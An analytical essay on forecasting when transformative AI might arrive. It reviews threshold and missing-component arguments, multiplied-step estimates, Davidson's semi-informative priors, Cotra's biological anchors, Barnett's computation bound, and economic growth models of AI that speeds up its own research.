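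Nuclear physicists were much better placed to predict their threshold than AI forecasters are. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. By measuring the neutrons as the pile grew, they could work out in advance roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. This history suggests that people could see an AI threshold coming if they could measure the right quantities, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that we are "flying blind" with AI. Burtsev lists the quantities people would need to measure, and adds that current tests of AI research skills don't yet measure how much a gain in those skills raises the productivity of later AI development.

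The comparison can also exaggerate how fast AI would improve. A generation of neutrons in a bomb lasts about ten billionths of a second, whereas companies take months to develop an AI system. If each gain led to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next system, and each system took six months, the gains would double about every ten months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the most extreme kind of growth requires the time for each round to shrink rapidly towards zero.

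In Burtsev's model, growth just above the threshold looks like ordinary progress, which supports Hastings-Woodhouse's warning that a company could cross it without noticing. Fast progress doesn't prove that a company has crossed the threshold, because more people or more chips can also speed up research. Self-improvement may also stop as research becomes harder, possibly before AI becomes transformative.

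### One missing component

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may lack only one important ability, such as long-term memory or the capacity to keep learning after training, and that everything else might "click" once a company supplies it. They say any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another candidate, arguing that a system's improvements can build on one another only if the system is capable of self-reference.

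Small improvements in individual abilities can greatly raise the success rate of a project that needs all of them. Suppose a research project requires ten independent abilities and fails if any one of them fails. If each works 80% of the time, the project succeeds 11% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% each, 90% of the time. If nine abilities are perfect and the tenth is absent, the project never succeeds, and adding a perfect tenth raises the success rate from zero to 100%.

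To estimate a date from this, we would need to know how many abilities are missing and how hard they are to supply. A long list of candidates suggests that we don't know. One advantage over the other analogies is that researchers can test some of the components separately. If AI systems had excellent judgement and planning but poor memory, we would have reason to expect a large jump from better memory, whereas fixing one ability would help much less if they were mediocre at all three.

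### The case for smooth progress

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it with visible effects. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. They found ten, including nuclear weapons, that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, though they had to search widely to find that many.

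Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would automate much of the economy before it could fully automate research, because research requires a broad set of skills. If so, the public would see plenty of change before an intelligence explosion. The main reply is that AI companies have unusually good reasons to automate their own work first, and that they do most of that work on computers, where AI is strongest.

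El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that performance has followed smooth scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error falls as companies use more computing power and data. He sees no sign of an inflection point even though computing power grew more than a millionfold, and he thinks this undermines the defence that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet. He adds that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one.

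This evidence has several problems. El Louadi calculated his curve of falling error by putting the growth in computing power into an existing scaling law, so the curve would be smooth even if the real error hadn't fallen smoothly. Even a measured curve might not be conclusive, because the error that scaling laws track isn't the ability to do research, and MIRI doubts that anyone can infer practical capabilities from it. The sixty years are weak evidence too. People handled uranium for 150 years without starting a chain reaction, and for most of those sixty years no AI could do useful AI research.

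El Louadi also argues that progress is becoming more expensive. He reports that yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Rising costs are a serious argument against self-sustaining improvement, but MMLU is poor evidence of them because its maximum score is 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached it.

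Others share his broader scepticism. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists several critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, who think arguments for an intelligence explosion assume rapidly accelerating growth without enough evidence.

Smooth progress can still be fast, as Christiano implied in 2026 when he warned of a possible catastrophe within six months. People who expect progress to ramp up gradually should also have predicted that a speed-up like the one METR measured at Anthropic would happen at some point.

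### From "not ruled out" to 10%

In another part of the supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that not knowing when AI is coming isn't the same as knowing it's a long way off. They give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first test was six years away. They also cite superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems did in July of that year.

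This is a good answer to someone who is certain that AI is decades away. But many technologies have also arrived later than experts expected. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, of which 27 had been too optimistic and the other four were for dates that hadn't yet passed. Both lists are made up of selected examples, so we can't use either to estimate how often a surprising technology arrives early.

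Anyone who gives a number has to justify it. Saying that we can't be 95% confident that transformative AI won't arrive within two years means claiming that the probability it will is above 5%. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from our not knowing where the threshold is.

Suppose that effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold each year, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next *N* tenfold increases. The chance of crossing it within two years is then 2/*N*. If we also assume a 50% chance that progress after the crossing is fast enough for transformative AI to arrive within the same two years, the chance of arrival in that period is 1/*N*.

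A 10% estimate therefore requires *N* to be 10, which means that the threshold must lie within a ten-billionfold increase in effective compute. Somebody who allows for 50 tenfold increases should estimate 2%, and somebody who is sure that five will be enough should estimate 20%. People who hold any of these three estimates agree that an arrival within two years is possible, but they disagree about how far away the threshold could be, and the argument from ignorance doesn't settle that.

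MIRI admits that there is no sophisticated formal method for calculating when superintelligence will arrive, but it reports Yudkowsky's guess that getting there needs between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. MIRI also says it would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away. It bases this on recent progress and the enormous research effort, because ignorance alone would not justify that view.

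We can use Yudkowsky's guess to estimate the chance of superintelligence within two years if we add a few assumptions. He and Soares write that the transformer appeared in 2017 and matured in 2022. If the next innovation also took five years to mature, one that nobody has made yet couldn't produce superintelligence within two years, so almost all of the probability would come from the case where no further innovation is necessary. If zero, one and two further innovations are equally likely to be needed, that case has a probability of one third. The estimate would then be 10% if existing methods, assuming they can reach superintelligence at all, have a 30% chance of doing so within two years. It would be higher if a company already had a breakthrough that it hadn't announced, or if AI made the next one mature faster.

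Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, so they think the possibility of an early date is enough reason to act now, even without such a calculation.

### Seven routes to 2035

Convergence Analysis tries to describe how transformative AI could arrive by 2035. Its first five scenarios depend on whether growth in computing power meets serious obstacles, whether investment and other outside forces can overcome them, whether AI begins to do AI research, and how much that research speeds up progress. The last two depend on new kinds of system.

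| Scenario | Does growth in computing power run into serious trouble? | How transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Larger training runs are enough |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Better AI attracts money, which pays for more computing power and still better AI |
| New Spark | Yes | Automated research keeps progress at its current rate, and the target was already near |
| New Engine | Yes | Automated research accelerates progress enough to reach even a distant target |
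| Dual Engine | No | Larger training runs and automated research work together |
| LLM Hybrid | Not central | A new design combines language models with symbolic reasoning or new ways of learning |
| Intelligent Network | Not central | Many narrow systems work together as one transformative system |

Convergence Analysis doesn't consider any of these routes especially likely, but its argument based on their number is somewhat persuasive. If one route slows down, another could take over, which is an advantage over a forecast that depends on a single trend. For example, a shortage of training data might stop the Straight Path but not the LLM Hybrid.

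A reader of the report asked whether seven "plausibles" add up to a "likely". The author replied that a first attempt at a numerical model was so sensitive to small changes in its inputs that it didn't seem useful. The combined probability also depends on how the routes are related. If each of the seven had a 10% chance of producing transformative AI by 2035, the chance that at least one would do so is about 52% if the routes are independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together.

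| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| No two can succeed together | 70% |
| They are independent | 52% |
| All need a condition that has a 20% chance of holding; if it holds, each has an independent 50% chance | 20% |
| They all succeed or all fail | 10% |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because every route requires transformative AI to be achievable within ten years, and a war that cut off the supply of chips would hinder most of them. If transformative AI isn't achievable in that time, all the routes fail together. Adding the seven probabilities would give 70% when the right answer was 20%.

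The first five scenarios are branches of a tree, so a forecaster who follows the tree can add their probabilities. But the forecaster has to divide 100% among all the branches, including those where transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2035. People who judge vivid stories one at a time, by asking only whether each seems plausible, can easily give them too much total probability.

### Ten steps to 2043

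Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a very low probability by listing the steps that have to succeed and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. They wrote their essay for a contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. At the time, Allyn-Feuer was working on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

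| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail the process | 70% |
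| AI doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten figures gives 0.4%. Most of the reduction comes from the first five steps, which would give only 1.1% even if we were sure that nothing would derail development. The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. The figure isn't lower because they are very unsure how much computation human-level AI would need.

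"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" sets an unusually demanding target. By 2043, AI must be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at $25 an hour or less. This definition excludes an AI that is as intelligent as a human and writes well-cited scientific papers but costs too much to use widely. Such a system might well be able to automate AI research, where companies would pay far more than $25 an hour. Keeping the paper's figures for algorithms, learning and derailment but dropping the steps for cost, robots and mass production raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 9%. This calculation is rough, since an AI researcher would still need a lot of computing power, but it shows how much the low estimate depends on the definition.

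Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. For the product to reach 10%, the probabilities would need to average about 79%. The framework is still fair if every step is necessary and each probability fully accounts for the earlier steps having succeeded, but the second condition is hard to meet.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be a relatively easy problem, where each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is 17%, because the steps tend to succeed together. Success at the first step is evidence that the problem is easy, which raises the chance for the second step to 75%. Each further success raises it again, to 84% for the third step and almost 90% for the later ones. Multiplying ten 60% chances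 ignores this and gives 0.6%, which is too low by a factor of nearly thirty.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted some of their figures for this danger. They assume, for example, that the world would build chip factories and power plants much faster if it were on track for such AI. They also think that success would make war and regulation more likely, so a full adjustment doesn't always raise the answer. Their 40% for fast learning is harder to defend. They justify it by pointing out that people need decades of practice to master complex jobs, but this step already assumes that researchers have invented algorithms for transformative AI. Better ways of learning should be much less surprising if that has happened.

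Long lists of steps also leave out ways around an obstacle. If each of ten steps has a 50% chance, the product is 0.1%. If there is also a 30% chance of getting around any step that fails, each step's chance rises to 65% and the product rises to 1.3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept their steps general enough to avoid this problem.

### Which of the ten steps events have tested

The steps have until 2043 to happen, so events since 2023 can mostly test only the reasoning behind them. The learning step has had the clearest test. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI would struggle to master complex work without years of sequential practice in the real world. The mathematical gold medals of 2025 suggest that they were too pessimistic about subjects where a computer can check many attempts at once. They had already explained that AI mastered chess and Go so quickly because it could practice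 quickly. Much other work can't be practiced that fast. For example, an AI chef still can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can.

For the algorithms step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied partly on AI's slow progress in walking, driving and radiology. They cited Boston Dynamics as a leading robot maker that didn't use deep neural networks for walking, but it has since trained its Atlas robot to walk and run with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise. These results weaken the claim that something fundamental was missing, but the two had said they wouldn't be surprised if self-driving cars succeeded commercially this decade. Radiology has gone more as they expected. In 2016, the AI researcher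 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them, but the profession still exists ten years later.

El Louadi's figures show that spending on AI has grown quickly, which is mildly encouraging for the step about chips and electricity. None of the wars, pandemics or depressions on the list had derailed AI development by late 2026. If the risk of war were spread evenly over the years to 2043, the years already passed without such a war would raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to about 75%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most of the danger to come when powerful AI is in sight, so that increase may be too large. The 16% for running costs has not been tested directly, because nobody knows yet how much computing power human-level AI needs.

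## Priors from past research and estimates of required computing power

Around 2020, two researchers at the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to replace guesses about when AI would arrive with calculations. Tom Davidson asked how long ambitious research projects usually take, and Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. Both methods give an early date without assuming where the self-improvement threshold is, because both leave out AI that speeds up its own research. Forecasters now mostly use other methods, but these two are old enough that we can check some of their assumptions against what has happened since.

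### Research as a series of trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is by 2036.

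He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every failure makes a low chance more plausible. If the estimate for the very first year was 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the estimate for the next year is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The larger *v* is, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually sets *v* to 1, which implies a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years.

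His central value for *N* is 300. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364, or 0.27%. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 failures lower the annual estimate only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

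The starting estimate matters much more. In this table, the chances by 2036 are Davidson's, and the 10% dates follow from the same formula.

| Estimate for the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | 10% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 2033 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 2039 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2061 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2139 |

To choose a starting estimate, Davidson looked at other kinds of discovery. Eleven major achievements in science and technology had taken a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but he considered all his arguments for it fairly weak.

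He also tried assuming complete ignorance, using a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for such cases. The rule sets *N* to 2 and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd. So even someone who claims to know nothing about the difficulty of AGI has to choose a starting estimate.

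### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of research as a trial. He took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and 11% as the growth of AI research, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half normal years. The 64 past failures become about 159 and the 16 future trials become about 40, so the chance by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. The added future trials raise the estimate by more than the added past failures lower it.

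In a third version, each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run counts as a trial. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, while spending on the largest run rose from $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. His central estimate in this version was 15%. The estimate rose partly because he gave half the weight to a recent starting date for serious attempts, which discards most of the earlier failures.

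Davidson gave each of the three counts a weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, reports Davidson's estimate for 2060 as 13%, so Davidson's estimate probably reached 10% in the 2040s.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that his results don't depend on taking the trials literally. He simulated a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years that version's annual estimates were within a factor of two of the simple version's, though this doesn't help with choosing *N*.

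Davidson acknowledged that his near-term estimates were too high because the isolated person doesn't know how far AI was from AGI in 2020. By 2026, not knowing how far AI is from AGI probably makes the estimates too low.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, measured in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. Davidson's report explains two of her figures. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it does about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life, which is one guess at the computation needed to learn to be an intelligent adult. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution did 10⁴¹ FLOP. For estimates between these extremes, she considered training an AI model about as large as a brain on tasks that take seconds, weeks or years.

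She gave each guess a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. This produced a probability distribution over the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. She then lowered the requirement each year to account for better algorithms, and projected how much computation a developer could afford as prices fell and budgets rose. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within what a developer could afford by then.

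Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance that training transformative AI becomes affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Karnofsky, who was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, summarised the early part of the forecast as a more than 10% chance by 2036. The AI itself could arrive later than the date when training becomes affordable.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's calculation assumes. He used Cotra's report to judge which probabilities were hard to defend, and had little sympathy for estimates below 10% or above 50% for the chance of transformative AI by 2036. He thought the report understated the chance of an early arrival, partly because it doesn't model a loop in which profits from AI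 could pay for research that makes AI better and more profitable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors altogether and expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculations irrelevant. David Schneider-Joseph makes a narrower criticism, in a comment reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, of Cotra's assumption that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. He points out that she based it partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. A tenfold error in the assumption would move the date when the required computing power becomes affordable by nearly two years at the growth rate Cotra expected.

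### Barnett's upper bound

In 2023, Matthew Barnett took a different approach, based on how well AI imitates human writing. Scaling laws predict the gap between a language model's average error and the lowest error any predictor could achieve. This gap is also the average evidence that each word gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's writing from a human's. If the gap is 0.01 per word on the natural-log scale, the judge needs about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. Cutting the gap to a tenth of that raises the number to about 4,600.

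If a model's writing were indistinguishable from a scientist's over the length of a research paper, the model could presumably do the thinking that goes into the paper. A scaling law gives the computation needed to train such a model. This figure is an upper bound, since other ways of training a capable scientist may need less computation. The year when companies can afford that much computation is therefore a latest date, assuming they can also find enough data. The bound doesn't give an early date by itself, because it doesn't show how much less computation might be enough.

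A critic complained that Barnett had used a distribution built from upper-bound assumptions as his overall view. The critic read its peak as about 10³⁵ FLOP, whereas 10²⁹ seemed reasonable to him. Barnett denied this, saying he had already lowered the bound by a few orders of magnitude, so his own estimate was centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from GPT-4's roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, it will reach 10²⁹ in four years, 10³² in seven and 10³⁵ in ten. Barnett's judgement of how far to go below the bound affects the early date more than the bound itself does.

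Barnett's first published estimate gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2030. A critic replied that another computation-based model gave 28% on aggressive settings. Barnett defended a lower figure by pointing to regulation, war and slow progress in robotics, but he raised his estimate to 5% and later to 18%. He explained that the original figure was partly due to the sliders on the forecasting site Metaculus, which made it hard to draw a curve that stayed low until 2026 and then rose steeply.

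### Where the lower tail comes from

Forecasters who use computation anchors can rule out amounts of training computation that companies have already used without producing transformative AI. For example, training GPT-4 took about ten times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, and GPT-4 didn't transform society.

Barnett's estimate in spring 2023 illustrates how this sets an early date. We assume the required computing power follows a bell curve on a log scale, centred on 10³² FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. We rule out everything up to 10²⁵ FLOP, rescale the remaining probability to 100%, and find the amount with 10% of the probability below it. The table shows how many years from spring 2023 it takes to reach that amount, using standard deviations of two, three and four orders of magnitude.

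| Standard deviation | Probability crossed out | Amount with 10% below it | 10% date at tenfold growth a year | 10% date at 3.6-fold growth | Median at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.02% | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 4.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 1% | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.3 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 4% | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

At tenfold growth, increasing the standard deviation from three to four orders of magnitude makes the 10% date about eight months earlier, and reducing it to two makes the date just over a year later. The median hardly changes. Accounting for past attempts matters most when the standard deviation is large. At four orders of magnitude, ignoring them would put the 10% date only 1.9 years away.

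After three years of tenfold growth, companies have tried 10²⁸ FLOP, measured in 2023 algorithms. We now have to cross out 9% of the original distribution instead of 1%. From spring 2026, the 10% date is 1.7, 1.3 or 1.2 years away for the three spreads, so the choice of spread now matters much less. The centre still matters a great deal. If we move it to 10³⁵ and keep the middle spread, the 10% date is 3.3 years away instead of 1.3.

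Ruling out every amount of computation already tried also goes too far, because a company might use enough computation but train on the wrong data, or train a capable model and take a year to learn how to use it. If past attempts rule out only half of the probability at those amounts, the other half is the probability that someone could build transformative AI with today's computation by finding a better method. If someone would find that method quickly, the 10% date in the middle case moves from 1.3 years away to about nine months away.

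### Growth since 2020

Cotra's largest known error was her estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed their efficiency would double every two and a half years. Her main source had measured a doubling every 16 months for image recognition, but she chose a slower rate because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than transformative AI. She admitted she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model.

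Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a comparison by John Crox to explain what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Over six years, the difference compounds to almost 700-fold. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised the model for using single values for such inputs. If Cotra had given faster growth some probability, the date by which she gave transformative AI a 10% chance would have been earlier, even with the same central estimate.

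Effective compute grew about as much in the six years to 2026 as Cotra expected it to grow in eleven. Companies had therefore reached roughly the amount she expected for 2031, the year by which she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving. She thought there was about a 10% chance that this much compute would be enough, and it has not produced transformative AI, which is some evidence that the requirement is higher. But companies are also reaching the larger amounts that might be enough much sooner than she expected.

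Davidson's count of computation changes similarly. In his lower-spending case, the largest training run would use about 2,200 times as much computation in 2036 as in 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year produces that increase in six years. His central inputs for that case gave a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044, counting five doublings of computation as one doubling of research. After six years of faster growth without AGI, that date becomes about 2036, provided the growth lasts.

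Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She also gave a 10% chance by 2026, which left 5% for the next four years. One reader called this drop in probability unjustified and suggested 5% for 2026 instead. Cotra later gave a less demanding milestone a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028. In early 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering skills for that year already seemed much too conservative.

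In 2023, Davidson built a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and projections, the median moved to 2030. Correcting the growth rates therefore moved the median by 13 years, compared with ten years for including AI's effect on research.

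## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model gave an earlier date because it let AI speed up its own research. The size of that effect depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and several groups have adapted equations from the economics of innovation to estimate it. Many of these growth models start on the day AI takes over the research, so we can use them to study under what conditions progress would keep accelerating afterwards and how much time that would save, but not to estimate when that day will come.

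### When growth sustains itself

Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling *S* gives twice as much useful AI work from the same chips. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the same amount of research raises *S* by a smaller percentage as *S* grows. A simple equation for this is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R* × *S*^(−1/*r*)

Here *R* is research effort, *k* is a constant and *r* is the returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is low, ideas quickly get harder to find. With a fixed team of human researchers, growth slows whatever the value of *r*.

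Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *S* then doubles the amount of research, so *R* is proportional to *S* and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down even though the AI workforce keeps expanding. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes two months.

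| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 8.3 months | 107 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 6.5 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 5.4 months | 12.6 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 4.8 months | 8.7 months |
| 3.0 | 37% shorter | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |

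Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. They take under nine months if *r* is 1.5 and almost nine years if it is 0.7. For three doublings, which make the software eight times better, the difference is only three and a half months. The value of *r* therefore matters a great deal if transformative AI requires software far better than the first automated researchers, and much less if an eightfold improvement is enough.

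*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with an AI that initially writes one research paper a month. If its efficiency doubles after 2 papers, again after 6 more and again after 18 more, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real progress would slow down before then, because physical limits would reduce *r*.

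Even growth that eventually slows could be fast at first. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With *r* at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They compare this with a very rough estimate of 64-fold a year for current progress in software and hardware combined. The 30-fold improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

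### Evidence on the returns to research

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson estimated the growth rate of software from several fields of computing. OpenAI had found, for example, that image recognition programs in 2017 needed one eighteenth of the computing power of 2012 programs for the same results. From such evidence, Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of running AI doubles about every six months. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the number of human researchers, which would put *r* above 1.

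Estimates of *r* are weakest in how they measure effort. If software doubles twice a year and the number of researchers doubles once, *r* appears to be 2. But researchers have also had more computing power for experiments every year. If effort is measured to include that computing power and doubles twice a year, *r* is only 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the paper describes the data on both research effort and its results as very imperfect.

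*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The paper assumes that research effort roughly triples each year, because staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Dividing each estimate by the growth in research effort gives a value of *r*. In the table, pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text.

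| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 |

If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings would take more than three years with the 2.5-fold estimate and about six months with the 10-fold one. The highest value of *r* may be too high, because effort may have grown more than threefold a year in the period when algorithms improved tenfold. All five values come from research by humans, and AI researchers might run out of ideas sooner or later than humans would.

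### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

So far we have assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

To allow for this, let *e* be the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%. Growth then accelerates only if *r* × *e* is above 1. If researchers and experiments matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, *e* could be one half, meaning that four times as many researchers do twice as much research. In that case *r* would have to be above 2.

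The problem is worse if researchers can't substitute for experiments. Suppose research effort equals 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*), where *L* is the amount of labour and *E* the number of experiments, both starting at 1. If *E* stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises research effort to about 1.8, and infinite labour raises it only to 2. The company would get one burst of faster progress and would then have to wait for more chips to run more experiments.

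Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of software lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, *e* goes back to 1 and the original condition applies. Their argument holds only if experiments that use less computing power are still informative. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that recent algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, a company with a fixed stock of chips could invent better algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them.

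Two members of the group, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, earlier used changes in the relative prices of labour and experiments to estimate how well labour can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive. The group suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both doubled. If doubling the researchers alone gave almost as much progress as doubling both, computing power would be a weak constraint.

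### Waiting for the next model

An improved algorithm may not help with further research until a company has trained a new model with it, which can take months. In the worked example with *r* at 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about a week, which is possible only if AI researchers benefit from each discovery immediately.

Suppose the AI researchers improve only when the next model is ready, and then all at once. If each model takes two months, ten doublings take about 14 months instead of the 8.7 they take without this delay. If each model takes six months, the ten doublings take about 21 months. Progress still accelerates. With two-month rounds, software improves 1.7-fold in the first round and 5.7-fold in the seventh.

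Eth and Davidson point out that companies could use some of their software gains to shorten training. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

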